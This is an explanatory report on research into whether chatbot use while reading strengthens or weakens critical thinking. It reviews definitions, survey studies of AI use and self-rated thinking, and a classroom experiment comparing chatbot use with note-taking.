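# Can AI feedback build critical thinking in readers, or does it do the thinking for them?

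## What critical thinking and cognitive offloading mean, and how studies test for them

A language model is an AI system that produces text in reply to text, and a chatbot is a language model that people can talk to. Many people now use chatbots while reading, to summarize an article, explain a term, or check whether a claim is true. In a 2025 British survey cited in *A new kind of cognitive tool* (Kelly and Burkell, 2025), 58 percent of undergraduates used AI to explain concepts, up from 36 percent a year earlier. Psychologists and education researchers have begun to test whether this help makes readers better at judging what they read or less able to judge it alone. Their work relies on two ideas, critical thinking and cognitive offloading.

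### Critical thinking

Critical thinking means judging whether a claim is well supported, by weighing evidence, assumptions and alternatives, before accepting or rejecting it. The NSW Department of Education's *Teaching Critical Thinking*, a review from an Australian state government, lists the lack of an agreed definition first among the research problems. In American Educator's *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking* (2020), the cognitive psychologist Daniel Willingham offers a commonsense definition, in which the thinking must be new rather than remembered from an earlier case, must be self-directed, and must respect conventions that tend to lead to useful conclusions, such as considering both sides. Because Willingham requires self-direction, a reader who reaches the right verdict on an article because a chatbot led her to it has not thought critically about the article under his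 definition.

Critical thinking is hard to pin down because it depends on knowing the subject. Paul Kirschner, an educational psychologist at the Open University of the Netherlands, told Panke in *Knowledge-Rich Curriculum as a Human Right* that nobody solves a chess problem without knowing how to play chess. Willingham gives the example of newspaper opinion pieces. Students may remember the advice to examine an author's logic, and see that it applies, but still be unable to follow it because they know too little about the topic. Even experts struggle just outside their own specialty, as neurologists do when they diagnose cardiac cases.

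In an older article, republished by Reading Rockets as *Critical Thinking*, Willingham describes an experiment in which participants studied a worked problem about buying vegetables for a garden. They then tried a puzzle about a marching band that had one player left over whether it marched in twelves, eights or threes. Both problems called for the least common multiple, but only 19 percent saw the connection and used it. Even when the experimenters pointed out that the problems were similar, only 35 percent solved the puzzle. In another experiment, people who had just read about rebels attacking a fortress could not apply the story to destroying a tumour with rays, but nearly all of them could once someone mentioned that it might help. People sometimes lack the knowledge to carry out a piece of reasoning, and sometimes have it but don't notice that they should use it. A well-timed reminder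 solves the second problem but does much less for the first.

The education writer Stephen Downes disputed that critical thinking is so tied to subjects, arguing in *Critical Thinking Redux* (2009) that a reader can catch a bad inference by its form. Suppose a columnist writes that if the new road had caused the flood, the field beside it would be wet; the field is wet; so the road caused the flood. A reader needs no hydrology to see the fault, which logicians call affirming the consequent. Willingham grants that such principles hold in every field, but replies that people who learn one in one setting often fail to use it in the next. They understand that two throws are too few to judge a pair of dice, then decide that a student with two poor marks is simply bad at maths. Lodge and Loble (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education*, mostly agree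 with Willingham but allow that some logic and argument analysis does transfer, as does the ability to recognise when one doesn't know enough. That seems about right, and it means that a study which tests readers on a single topic measures their judgement of that topic and perhaps not much else.

Researchers also use different measures. The cheapest is self-report, where a questionnaire asks people how often they question a source or how hard they thought. It records what people believe about their own thinking, which can be far from accurate. *AI会削弱学生批判性思维* ("Will AI weaken students' critical thinking?"), a Chinese newspaper article (张, 2026), describes a study of young Filipinos in which 63 percent felt confident that they could spot fake news, but only 26 percent could.

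Reasoning puzzles and multiple-choice tests are quick to score because they have right answers, but a right answer does not show how the person reached it. One researcher asked college students to think aloud while answering history questions from a US national assessment. According to Willingham, the students did little critical thinking and a lot of gaming the questions. Written answers graded for the quality of their reasoning come closest to measuring critical thinking itself, but they are expensive to mark, and graders have to agree on what good reasoning looks like. The same person might report thinking harder, score the same on puzzles and write a weaker critique, so a finding about "critical thinking" is hard to interpret without knowing which of these the researchers measured.

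### Cognitive offloading

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as notes, a calculator or a chatbot, to reduce the mental work a task demands. The standard definition, which the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert gave in 2016, is "physical action to alter the information processing requirements of a task" so as to make it less demanding. *Individual differences in cognitive offloading*, which quotes them, gives the example of setting an alarm to take a cake out of the oven before it burns.

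People decide whether to offload partly by weighing the time and effort involved. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (2021) explains that they use a tool more when it is easy to use and rely more on memory when it is slow or laborious. They also tend to offload more than they need to, a pattern that *Get the unbalance right* notes for reminders. Asking a chatbot takes a reader a few seconds and one sentence of typing, so on this evidence, one would expect readers to use it heavily whether or not it does them any good.

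Working memory, the mental space where people hold and combine information, is small, so offloading some of that information to a tool often leaves room for something else. *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments* summarises an experiment by Storm and Stone in which people who could save one list of words on a computer had less interference from that list when they learned the next.

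Lodge and Loble separate helpful from harmful offloading by the kind of effort the tool removes. Psychologists use "extraneous load" for effort that is incidental to a task, such as the effort of following a confusing worksheet or a distracting layout. Intrinsic load is the difficulty of the material itself, and working through it is how a person learns. A student who lets AI check the grammar of her history essay, and spends the freed effort on evaluating her evidence, has shed extraneous load. If she asks for the whole essay, she skips the retrieving, analysing and connecting that the essay was meant to make her practise. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners*, add that the freed effort has to go into other worthwhile thinking, or learning can still suffer.

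Whether offloading a task helps or harms depends on what the learner is trying to learn. A spell-checker does no harm to a historian but defeats the purpose for a child learning to spell. Researchers also disagree about which tasks are safe to offload. Lodge and Loble count asking AI to brainstorm counter-arguments as helpful. They cite a study of 240 students by Hong and colleagues, in which a group that learned to delegate brainstorming and grammar but do the analysis themselves improved more in critical thinking than the control groups. Kelly and Burkell think brainstorming and explanation are risky to hand over, because schools exist to build the ability to come up with ideas and work out a hard text. The study gives Lodge and Loble some support, though it was quasi-experimental, meaning that the researchers did not assign each student to a group at random. For someone reading an argument,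 Kelly and Burkell's position is stronger in one respect. Thinking of alternatives is part of critical thinking, so a reader who gets her counter-arguments from a chatbot has handed over part of the skill.

### The calculator argument and the reply

A familiar argument for not worrying about AI is that people had similar fears about writing and calculators. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warned that writing would make people forgetful. But writing also helps people work on their thoughts, because they can reread them, move them, compare them and cross them out, which is hard to do in the head. Kelly and Burkell recount a magazine survey from the mid-1970s in which 72 percent of respondents opposed giving calculators to seventh-graders, and a common fear was that they would become a crutch. Defenders answered that pupils freed from arithmetic could attempt more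 complicated and relevant problems. Calculators came into wide use, and Kelly and Burkell, who are not enthusiastic about AI in schools, find little empirical evidence that they damaged arithmetic skills. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called ChatGPT "a calculator for words".

Kelly and Burkell reply that the comparison with a calculator is wrong, or at most half right. A calculator does a small routine part of a larger task and leaves the rest to the pupil. A satellite navigation system does nearly the whole task by picking the route and announcing the turns. A systematic review by Miola and colleagues found that people who rely more on such systems know their surroundings less well and rate their own sense of direction lower. Pupils usually learn arithmetic before they use a calculator, but a new driver may never learn to navigate without help. A language model can act like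 a calculator by proofreading an essay, or like a navigation system by writing it. When it writes the essay, it does work that would otherwise have exercised the student's critical thinking.

The navigation evidence is weaker than it first looks because it is correlational, and the review found that people with a poor sense of direction use navigation tools more, which then weakens their sense of direction further. Armitage and Redshaw (2024), in *Can you help me*, also point out that people have always outsourced thinking to other people, and a well-read friend can judge an article as easily as a chatbot can. But friends are sometimes busy or impatient. If people offload more when it takes less effort, they are likely to hand more of their reasoning to a chatbot that is always available than they did to any friend.

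The calculator argument still holds for people who already have the skill. A reader who has judged hundreds of opinion pieces may well use ten summaries to compare ten positions. In *Generative AI hasn't changed learning*, An, Baumer and colleagues at American liberal arts colleges argue that generative AI, which produces text or images, helps experts in this way but does not similarly help novices become experts. So the two sides disagree less about what calculators did than about what ordinary readers do with the effort they save, which experiments can test.

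### Desirable difficulty, and why ease feels like learning

A desirable difficulty is effort that slows a learner down at first but improves memory or understanding later. Examples include testing oneself and spacing study over several days. In a 2025 classroom study by Duplice, which Lodge and Loble describe, students who had to produce a vocabulary word from a cue remembered the words better in the long run than students who only reviewed them. But not all difficulty is useful. A badly printed worksheet slows everyone down without helping anyone learn, so an AI tool is not better for learning just because it takes more effort to use.

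Learners judge how much they have learned partly by how easy it felt. Deslauriers and colleagues found that students in active classes learned more than students in lectures but felt that they had learned less, because they took the effort for a sign of failure. Favero and colleagues cite this result when they warn about chatbots, whose answers are quick and fluent. Similarly, 张 reports a 2021 study in which people who had used Google mistook what they had found for what they knew, and overestimated how well they would answer questions without Google. A reader who finishes a clear AI summary may feel that she has understood the article, but that feeling is poor evidence that she has. Participants' own reports of how much they learned are therefore poor evidence in studies too.

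### One article, three kinds of help

Suppose a reader opens an opinion article arguing that her city should close its centre to cars because shop sales in a neighbouring city rose 8 percent in the year after it did the same. To judge the argument, she has to find the claim and its evidence, notice the assumption that the closure caused the rise, think of other explanations, weigh them, and come to a view.

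She might ask a chatbot for a summary and a verdict. It replies that the argument is weak because sales may have risen everywhere that year. That may be right, but the chatbot has done every step, and she only has to decide whether to believe it. Researchers call it overreliance if she accepts the verdict when it is wrong or when she had reason to check it.

A chatbot could instead ask her what else might have raised sales that year. She would then not have to notice for herself that other explanations are possible, which the tumour experiment suggests can be the hardest part. She would still have to think of the explanations and weigh them, unless she asked the chatbot to do that too. Such a question can serve as a scaffold, temporary help that lets a learner do a step herself and that the teacher or designer later withdraws. It works as one if she eventually asks the question unprompted.

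Alternatively, she writes her judgement first, saying that the article convinces her because sales went up. The chatbot then comments that she has not compared the city with places that stayed open to cars. She has already worked through the whole judgement herself, though with a gap, and the chatbot has only checked it. She still has to find the comparison and decide how much it matters, unless the comment supplies a corrected verdict for her to copy.

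A week later she reads that exam results improved at a school after it banned phones. This claim has the same weakness as the earlier one, but on a new subject. Does she think to ask about other schools?

### Practice scores and test scores

Assisted performance is how well people do while the AI is available. Unassisted performance is how well they do on a later task without it, such as reading that later article alone, and it is the main test of whether they learned anything. If the test comes after a delay, it also measures retention, which is what readers still remember and understand.

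A score means little on its own, so researchers compare it with the scores of a control group, who do the same task without the help being tested. Ideally they assign people to groups at random, so that any difference in what the groups already knew is due to chance. Readers who get the help can more easily outscore a control group that has only the article than one that has a search engine.

The scores below are invented. Two groups judge articles for an hour, one with a chatbot and one without. A week later, both groups judge new articles alone.

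| Invented scores out of 100 | Practice | Test a week later, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI group, average | 80 | 60 |
| Control group, average | 70 | 65 |
| Standard deviation in each group | 20 | 20 |
| Effect size (Cohen's d) | +0.50 | −0.25 |

The standard deviation (SD) describes how widely individual scores spread around the average. An effect size expresses the difference between groups in those units, so that results from different tests can be set side by side:

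d = (average of AI group − average of control group) ÷ SD

During practice, the AI group scores 10 points higher than the control group, or half a standard deviation, but on the test it scores 5 points lower, or a quarter of a standard deviation. Researchers usually call an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations small and one of 0.5 medium. If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the AI group scores higher than about 69 percent of the control group during practice and about 40 percent on the test.

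An effect size alone does not show that a difference is real. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data. For an effect of −0.25 with 50 people in each group, the interval runs from about −0.64 to +0.14, so the data are compatible with no harm or even a slight benefit. With 500 people in each group, it narrows to roughly −0.37 to −0.13, and chance becomes a poor explanation for the difference.

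Someone who saw only the practice column would conclude that the chatbot had improved people's judgement. Lodge and Loble call this pattern the performance paradox, and they suspect that many favourable studies of AI in education have measured only practice. They go too far in also counting post-tests and exams as assisted performance. A test taken without AI straight after a lesson measures what people can do alone, though not how much they will retain.

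The unassisted scores in the right-hand column matter even if readers always have a chatbot with them, because readers have to judge the chatbot's answers too. The chatbot is probably enough for looking up a date. In Chalkbeat's *In the era of AI, schools want students to think critically* (2026), Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, says that knowledge matters, but that AI makes it more pressing for children to learn how to think and solve problems, and that some facts may have to drop out of the curriculum. Zana Buçinca, who studies how people work with AI, told TIME (2026) that people are "implicitly assuming" they have the expertise to tell when AI is wrong. A reader's unassisted score comes closest to testing that assumption.

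## Surveys of people who use AI often

Most headlines about AI weakening critical thinking are based on surveys in which researchers ask people how much they use AI and how carefully they think, then check whether the answers are correlated. Dolan's *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* (2025), on the news site PsyPost, covered a survey by Michael Gerlich of SBS Swiss Business School. Berger's *AI might already be warping our brains* (2025), in Fortune, covered one by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, under a headline warning that AI leaves judgement "atrophied and unprepared". Neither survey asked participants to judge an article or argument, so neither measured how well they could do so without AI.

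### Heavy use and lower self-ratings

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, analysed questionnaires from 666 people in the UK recruited through social media. Participants rated how often they used AI tools and how far they relied on them for decisions, mostly on six-point scales. The questionnaire listed virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as examples of AI tools, so someone who follows a streaming service's film suggestions could count as a heavy user without ever using a chatbot. The questions on cognitive offloading were broader still, covering Google, smartphone reminders, and whether technology had made information faster to find.

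Gerlich measured critical thinking by asking people to rate themselves on eight questions, such as how often they compare several sources or reflect on their own biases. One question was how confident they are that they can tell fake news from real news. Among the young Filipinos mentioned earlier, that kind of confidence was a poor guide to actual ability. Gerlich writes that the questionnaire draws on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, an established test with 25 multiple-choice and 25 written-answer questions about realistic situations, but the published questionnaire has no such questions.

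People who reported more AI use rated their critical thinking lower. How much lower is unclear because the paper reports two sets of correlations. A correlation runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship.

| Pair of measures in Gerlich's survey | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|
| AI use and critical thinking | −0.49 | −0.68 |
| AI use and cognitive offloading | +0.89 | +0.72 |
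| Cognitive offloading and critical thinking | −0.48 | −0.75 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other. For AI use and critical thinking, that share is 24 percent if the correlation is −0.49 and 46 percent if it is −0.68. The lower figure is safer because Gerlich's regression, which predicts critical thinking from AI use and seven other terms, explains only 24 percent of the variation. A regression should explain at least as much as its best single predictor does alone, so this result conflicts with a correlation of −0.68. The lower figure may describe a single question, though, since the text gives −0.494 as the correlation for evaluating sources.

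Gerlich corrected the paper in September 2025. According to Gerlich's *Correction* (2025), one table had appeared twice, and replacing the duplicate did not affect the conclusions. The conflicting correlations remain. The new table covers "deep thinking activities", a separate question from critical thinking, but both tables give the same figures for the effect of education, so one of them is probably wrong.

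Participants aged 17 to 25 reported the most AI use and offloading and the lowest critical thinking, while those aged 46 and over showed the opposite pattern. However, only 110 of the 666 participants were in the youngest group. Nearly half of the whole sample had a doctorate, which few people finish by 25, so the older participants differed from the younger ones in education as well as in AI use. More educated participants also rated their critical thinking higher.

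A more careful survey, *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern for generative AI specifically. It analysed answers from 299 students of science, technology, engineering and maths (STEM) at five North American universities. The students rated their trust in generative AI, their routine use of it for coursework, and three habits: reflection (noticing gaps in their understanding), the need to understand why something works, and critical thinking, which the researchers defined much as this report does.

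The researchers used a structural equation model. Trust and critical thinking can't be observed directly, so they combined each student's answers to several related questions into one score for each. They then drew arrows from trust to use and from use to each habit. They chose the direction of the arrows themselves, and the software estimated only the strength of each link. On average, students who scored one standard deviation higher in trust scored 0.64 standard deviations higher in use. Students who scored one standard deviation higher in use scored 0.66 standard deviations lower in reflection, 0.41 lower in critical thinking and 0.21 lower in the need to understand. The link from trust to critical thinking by way of use is the product of the two estimates, 0.64 × −0.41, or about −0.26.

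Choudhuri and colleagues compared students with more and less experience of generative AI, and students early and late in their degrees, and found no significant difference in any of the relationships in their model. Heavy use was associated with lower self-ratings among experienced users too. Each experience group had only about 150 students, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference, but it doesn't support the idea that learning what AI gets wrong through practice is enough to protect students.

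### Confidence in the AI and confidence in oneself

The survey behind the Fortune headline, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week about particular tasks rather than general habits. Each described three tasks, and the researchers kept 936 examples. One nurse had ChatGPT write a pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients, then checked it against her hospital's guidelines. For each task, participants said whether they had thought critically and rated their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the output.

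Respondents reported thinking critically in 555 of the examples, or 59 percent. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking (a coefficient of −0.69 in log-odds). For example, a 60 percent chance of reporting critical thinking would become about 43 percent with one more point of confidence in the AI, other things being equal. The odds were about 30 percent higher for each extra point of confidence in oneself, and about 36 percent higher for each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output. General trust in AI made no detectable difference once the researchers had accounted for confidence on the specific task.

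Among the students Choudhuri and colleagues studied, those who felt more confident with computers used AI more, and through that use scored lower on critical thinking. Checking the AI's version of a report seems to go with confidence in writing the report oneself, not with confidence in using software.

It is often sensible to think less critically when little is at stake. Some participants said they hadn't bothered because the task was trivial, such as a social media post. Microsoft Research, where six of the seven authors worked, later summed up the survey as showing that people review less carefully when they see the stakes as low and more carefully when they see them as high. But Lee and colleagues did not record whether the AI's answers were right, so their data cannot separate overreliance from well-placed trust. Some participants were plainly too trusting, believing that whatever the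 AI told them was true.

Participants also said whether AI had changed the effort they put into six kinds of mental activity, from recalling facts to evaluating ideas. Between 55 and 79 percent of the answers reported less effort, depending on the activity. Evaluating is the closest of the six to critical thinking in the sense used here, which excludes recalling and summarising. It had the lowest share reporting less effort, at 55 percent, while 16 percent reported more. Lee and colleagues point out that people who reported less effort might be doing the same thinking with support, handing the thinking to the AI, or thinking less. They might also be describing the whole task, which had become easier, rather than the critical thinking in it.

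None of this showed that anyone's judgement had atrophied. The phrase in the headline comes from the paper's introduction, where the researchers restate Bainbridge's older argument about automation in general, that when machines handle the routine cases, people lose the practice they need for the exceptions.

### Surveys with more mixed results

Shaofeng Wang and Hao Zhang reached a more favourable result in March 2026. They surveyed 912 students in China, Europe and the United States, according to Tawnya Means in *Strategic Cognitive Offloading*. Students who treated AI as a partner in learning reported both delegating more to it and being more vigilant about its output. This suggests that people who delegate more work to AI don't always check it less.

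Wang and Zhang also found a U-shaped curve. In Hardman's account, *The "Cognitive Offloading" Paradox*, students who offloaded a moderate amount reported less "transformative learning" (deep changes in how they see a subject and their own thinking) than students who offloaded very little or a great deal. Downes (2026) instead writes that casual offloading reduces critical evaluation while deliberate offloading improves it. But the curve is not a finding about critical evaluation, because a student can feel that a course has changed her outlook without having become better at judging evidence. It also tracks how much students offloaded, so "casual" and "deliberate" are interpretations of its middle and upper end.

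Wang and Zhang looked for the U-shaped curve after their main analysis, by adding the square of offloading to the equation. The squared term had a coefficient of 0.102. A positive coefficient means that the line bends upwards, but it doesn't show that the line falls first, because a line that rises slowly and then steeply also bends upwards. The result justifies a new study designed to look for a U, but it is weak support for telling students to offload more.

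Two surveys of Chinese students suggest why averages can mislead. *When Thinking Is Outsourced* (Si, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorted 353 students into four types by how they worked with AI. About a quarter were "simple Q&A users", and 16 percent were "critical co-thinkers". Asking only how often students use AI would not distinguish these two groups. *From enhancement to over-reliance* followed 623 students over three rounds. Those who used AI more effectively reported more learning but also more over-reliance, which in turn went with less learning, so the same habit can both help and hurt a student.

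### Why the surveys cannot show that AI is the cause

A correlation between heavy AI use and weaker critical thinking doesn't show which causes the other. Heavy use might weaken critical thinking, but people who dislike weighing evidence also have more reason to ask a chatbot for the answer. Gerlich tried to explain the association with a mediation analysis, which splits it into a part that runs through a third measure, here cognitive offloading, and a part that doesn't. Of a total association of −0.42, he attributes −0.25 to offloading and −0.17 to AI use directly. But the calculation assumes that AI use comes first, which is the point in dispute. Choudhuri and colleagues write of "effects" for most of their paper, but acknowledge in their limitations that they report "associations rather than causation". Their data could also fit a model in which students who reflect less go on to use AI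 more.

A third factor, such as education, could also produce the pattern even if AI use had no effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 graduates all score 70 on a test of critical thinking and 100 non-graduates all score 50, however much they use AI. If 30 of the graduates and 70 of the non-graduates are heavy users, heavy users will average 56, which is 8 points below the light users' average of 64.

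Education probably explains only part of the −0.49 correlation between AI use and critical thinking in Gerlich's survey. Education correlated −0.34 with AI use and +0.34 with critical thinking, and multiplying the two gives about −0.12, a quarter of −0.49. Many factors that Gerlich did not measure, such as time pressure, could also contribute. A sales representative in Lee and colleagues' survey risked losing their job if they missed a daily quota. The quota was why they used AI and why they had little time to think about its output, so taking the chatbot away would not have given them more time to think.

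The other difficulty is that these surveys rely on self-reports. Reported effort does not measure skill, since an experienced editor may spot a bad argument in seconds with little effort, while a beginner works hard on it and gets it wrong. Lee and colleagues asked about actions that are signs of critical thinking, such as checking a source, because people find it hard to observe their own thinking. But people may overlook checks they make out of habit or claim checks they rarely make. Someone who has read that AI makes people lazy might also rate herself as lazier after using it. *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly criticises survey evidence linking AI use to weaker thinking, because much of it rests on perceived behaviour rather than task performance.

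### What the surveys are good for

Surveys can cover far more everyday uses of AI than laboratory studies can. Lee and colleagues' 936 examples include legal letters, lesson materials and computer code, and participants explained why they had or hadn't checked the results. Some lacked time, some thought checking was a colleague's job, and some didn't know enough about the subject to tell whether the AI was right. These problems need different remedies, and a reminder to think critically would do little to help the last group.

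Researchers can also use surveys to decide what to test. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025), a research workshop summary co-written by two members of Lee's team, lists the causal effects of AI on critical thinking as a question for experiments. Gerlich called for experiments too, and later ran one on guided prompting. If confidence in the AI reduces checking, as Lee and colleagues' result suggests, then people led to trust a chatbot more should miss more of its mistakes. Researchers can test that by randomly assigning people to hear that the chatbot is reliable or unreliable, planting errors in its answers, and counting how many each group catches.

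## Reading with a chatbot, taking notes, or searching the web

Experiments can test whether AI changes how well people read, because researchers decide who uses it. In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues (2025) asked pupils in seven English secondary schools to study short history passages by using a large language model (LLM) chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. Three days later the pupils took a surprise test without the chatbot, so their scores measure retention and unassisted performance.

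### Two groups and three ways of studying

The pupils were 14 and 15 years old. The researchers hoped to recruit 600 but ran out of time before the summer holidays of 2024, so only 405 took part. The analysis included 344 of them, and most of the others had missed the test. Four of the seven schools either selected pupils by ability or charged fees, and only 5.5 percent of the pupils received free school meals, which go to children from poorer families.

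Each pupil studied two passages of about 385 words, one on apartheid in South Africa and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Everyone studied one passage with the chatbot alone. For the other passage, the 184 pupils in group 1 took notes without the chatbot, and the 160 in group 2 had the chatbot and a notepad. The researchers assigned pupils to the groups at random and randomised the order of the passages and methods.

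Each pupil used two methods, so the researchers could compare that pupil's two scores, and it mattered little whether one group happened to contain stronger pupils. But no pupil tried both notes alone and notes plus chatbot, so stronger pupils in one group could skew that comparison.

The test had 22 questions on each passage and measured three things:

- **Literal retention** was memory for facts stated in the passage, tested with short-answer and multiple-choice questions worth 20 points.
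- **Comprehension** questions, worth 12 points, required pupils to connect information from different parts of the passage or infer something that it only implied.
- **Free recall** asked pupils to write down whatever they remembered, with a maximum of 50 points, since each passage contained 50 main ideas.

Three PhD students marked the written answers without knowing how each pupil had studied the passage. They agreed almost perfectly on the 35 pupils whose answers all three marked.

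### Pupils remembered more after taking notes

| Average score | Group 1: chatbot | Group 1: notes | Effect size | Group 2: chatbot | Group 2: both | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal retention (of 20) | 8.83 | 10.80 | 0.44 | 8.95 | 9.68 | 0.13 |
| Comprehension (of 12) | 4.00 | 4.89 | 0.38 | 3.80 | 4.11 | 0.14 |
| Free recall (of 50) | 4.32 | 5.36 | 0.21 | 4.32 | 4.20 | −0.02 |

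Group 1 scored 22 to 24 percent higher after note-taking than after using the chatbot. For literal retention, the difference was about two points out of 20, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.4 points after adjusting for factors such as school and passage. With either method, pupils could write down only about four or five of a passage's 50 main ideas three days after studying it.

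Kreijkes and colleagues calculated their effect sizes by dividing by the standard deviation of the differences between each pupil's two scores, whereas the formula given earlier uses the spread of the scores themselves. The choice makes little difference here, since the earlier formula gives 0.48 instead of 0.44 for literal retention and 0.36 instead of 0.38 for comprehension.

The result for group 2 is much weaker. Pupils who had both tools did better on literal retention and comprehension than those with the chatbot alone, but only just. The confidence interval for literal retention runs from 0.03 to 1.11 points and the one for comprehension starts at 0.00, so the true benefit could be close to nothing. Free recall showed no sign of a benefit, although the study had only about a 63 percent chance of detecting a small one. The paper's abstract is accurate in reporting that notes beat the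 chatbot whether or not pupils could also use the chatbot, but the advantage was larger for notes alone.

Copying is one likely reason that notes help less when pupils also have a chatbot. For about a quarter of the pupils in group 2, more than 70 percent of the three-word sequences in their notes also appeared in the chatbot's answers. For 16 percent of the pupils, more than 90 percent did. Group 2 wrote about 100 words on average, the same as the pupils who took notes without a chatbot, so a teacher glancing at the notepads might have seen no difference in effort.

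Compared with using the chatbot alone, taking notes alone raised pupils' scores more than using both tools did, by an estimated 1.35 points on literal retention and 0.59 on comprehension. Kreijkes and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because it compares two different groups of pupils.

Time doesn't seem to explain the results. Pupils spent about a minute longer on a passage when they took notes, but those who spent longer did not score significantly higher.

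### What pupils asked the chatbot

One might guess that the pupils did worse with the chatbot because they had it summarise the passage and stopped reading. The 4,929 messages they sent suggest otherwise. Nearly half (2,265) asked for more information or a deeper explanation, such as "why did it take so long to free nelson mandela". Ninety percent of pupils sent at least one message of this kind. Another 749 messages asked for a shorter version of the text, such as a summary or a timeline, and 615 asked for help with the text itself, for example "What is a sanction?" About 10 percent were irrelevant, including a request to hear about Harry Potter. (GPT-4 did most of the sorting, and a researcher who checked 500 messages disagreed with 5.6 percent of its labels.)

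Hofman, one of the researchers, wrote about the experiment for English teachers in *How note-taking and AI reading aids could work together to support learning*, and sees questions that go beyond the text as the kind of curiosity teachers hope to spark. That seems fair, since a pupil who asks why America was afraid of communism is hardly avoiding the work of reading about the Cuban Missile Crisis.

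Very few of the messages involved critical thinking, however. Only 54 asked for critical analysis or evaluation, and six questioned whether the chatbot could be trusted or where its information came from. This suggests that pupils who receive a chatbot and some advice about active reading will not start questioning its answers on their own. It isn't strong evidence that the pupils were gullible, because the researchers had asked them to understand and learn the passages, and a short textbook account of a well-known event gives a 15-year-old little reason to doubt it.

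### Why writing notes might help

Suppose a pupil is taking notes on a passage about the Cuban Missile Crisis. It says that the US was a capitalist country and feared that Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader, supported communism. To include this in her notes, she has to decide that it matters, rephrase it more briefly, and perhaps connect it with what comes later about the missiles. She could instead ask a chatbot, as one pupil did, "What are five key points from the entire text?" The chatbot then selects and rephrases the points, and may also connect them, so she only has to read the answer.

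Kreijkes and colleagues suggest that this difference explains their results. They draw on levels of processing, an older psychological theory that people remember information better when they have thought about its meaning and linked it to other things they know. *The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning*, a theoretical paper, applies the same idea to AI more generally. It argues that a language model gives students the results of an analysis they didn't have to do themselves, so they may remember even a rich explanation poorly.

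Pupils' ratings fit this account. On five-point scales, they rated the chatbot about half a point less difficult than note-taking and their effort a quarter of a point lower. But neither rating shows what they were thinking about. A pupil might ask the chatbot a question because she has noticed a gap in the passage, which takes thought, or because she can't be bothered to reread it. The messages look the same either way, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't tell these cases apart.

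A simpler explanation is that the chatbot drew pupils' attention away from the tested material, and they may have thought just as hard. The test covered only what was in the passages. One pupil asked for Mandela's life story, and if the chatbot told it well, the pupil may have learned a good deal that earned no marks. A pupil with only a notepad had nothing to look at but the passage. Kreijkes and colleagues also raise this possibility. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would have to test pupils on the wider topic as well as the passage. If the chatbot pupils did better on the wider questions, distraction would look like the better explanation.

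### Did the chatbot do any harm?

The experiment had no group that only read the passages, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot helped or hindered pupils' reading. Pupils who used the chatbot averaged nearly 9 out of 20 on literal retention. If pupils who only read had averaged 8, the chatbot would have helped a little, though less than notes did. If they had averaged 10, it would have hindered retention.

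Kreijkes and colleagues left out a reading-only group because they had too few pupils, did not want to tire them, and assumed that almost any activity beats passive reading. That assumption is reasonable for underlining or discussing a text, but whether it holds for using a chatbot is close to the question people want answered. The study therefore does not show that AI damages reading comprehension. A safer conclusion is that pupils who have 15 minutes and want to remember a short passage should take notes.

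Pupils also had more practice taking notes than using language models. About half said they often or always took notes when studying a text, compared with about 15 percent who used a language model that often. The researchers gave pupils written advice and a demonstration video but no chance to practise. After a month's experience, pupils might use the chatbot better, but they might also learn to get summaries from it faster.

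The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that was not the best available even in 2024 and is far behind the models of 2026. A newer model would make fewer mistakes and explain things more clearly, but clearer explanations might not help much if the problem is that pupils don't do the explaining themselves. The passages were also at a suitable level for the pupils, and a few pupils said they didn't know what to ask. A chatbot may be more useful to a reader who couldn't follow the text without it.

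Hofman adds that the pupils worked in supervised classrooms with nothing else to do, and that pupils trying to finish their homework quickly at home might behave differently. They could plausibly ask for more summaries and fewer life stories.

The largest limit for this report is that none of the three measures required pupils to judge whether a claim was well supported. The comprehension questions come closest, since connecting two statements in a text is part of working out whether one supports the other. If Willingham is right that critical thinking depends on knowing the subject, a pupil who remembers the Cuban Missile Crisis is also better placed to judge the next article that compares a new standoff to it. But an advantage of two points out of 20 is weak evidence for that kind of benefit.

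### Which method pupils preferred

Forty-two percent of pupils preferred the chatbot to note-taking, fewer than the majority reported in the paper's abstract. Another 27 percent preferred notes, and the rest had no preference or were not sure. Pupils also enjoyed the chatbot more, by about two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale, and rated it 0.4 points more helpful for understanding and learning the text. On average, the pupils in group 1 thought the chatbot had helped them more, but three days later they remembered more of the passage they had taken notes on.

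We would expect this if learners take effort as a sign that they are learning badly, as Deslauriers and colleagues found with students in active classes. But the pupils gave their ratings right after studying, when they didn't know that a test was coming. Some may have meant that the chatbot helped them follow the passage as they read it. It may well have done so, but nobody tested them until three days later. Pupils also rated their own performance on the task the same, on average, for both methods, so it would be too strong to say that the chatbot fooled them into thinking they had learned more.

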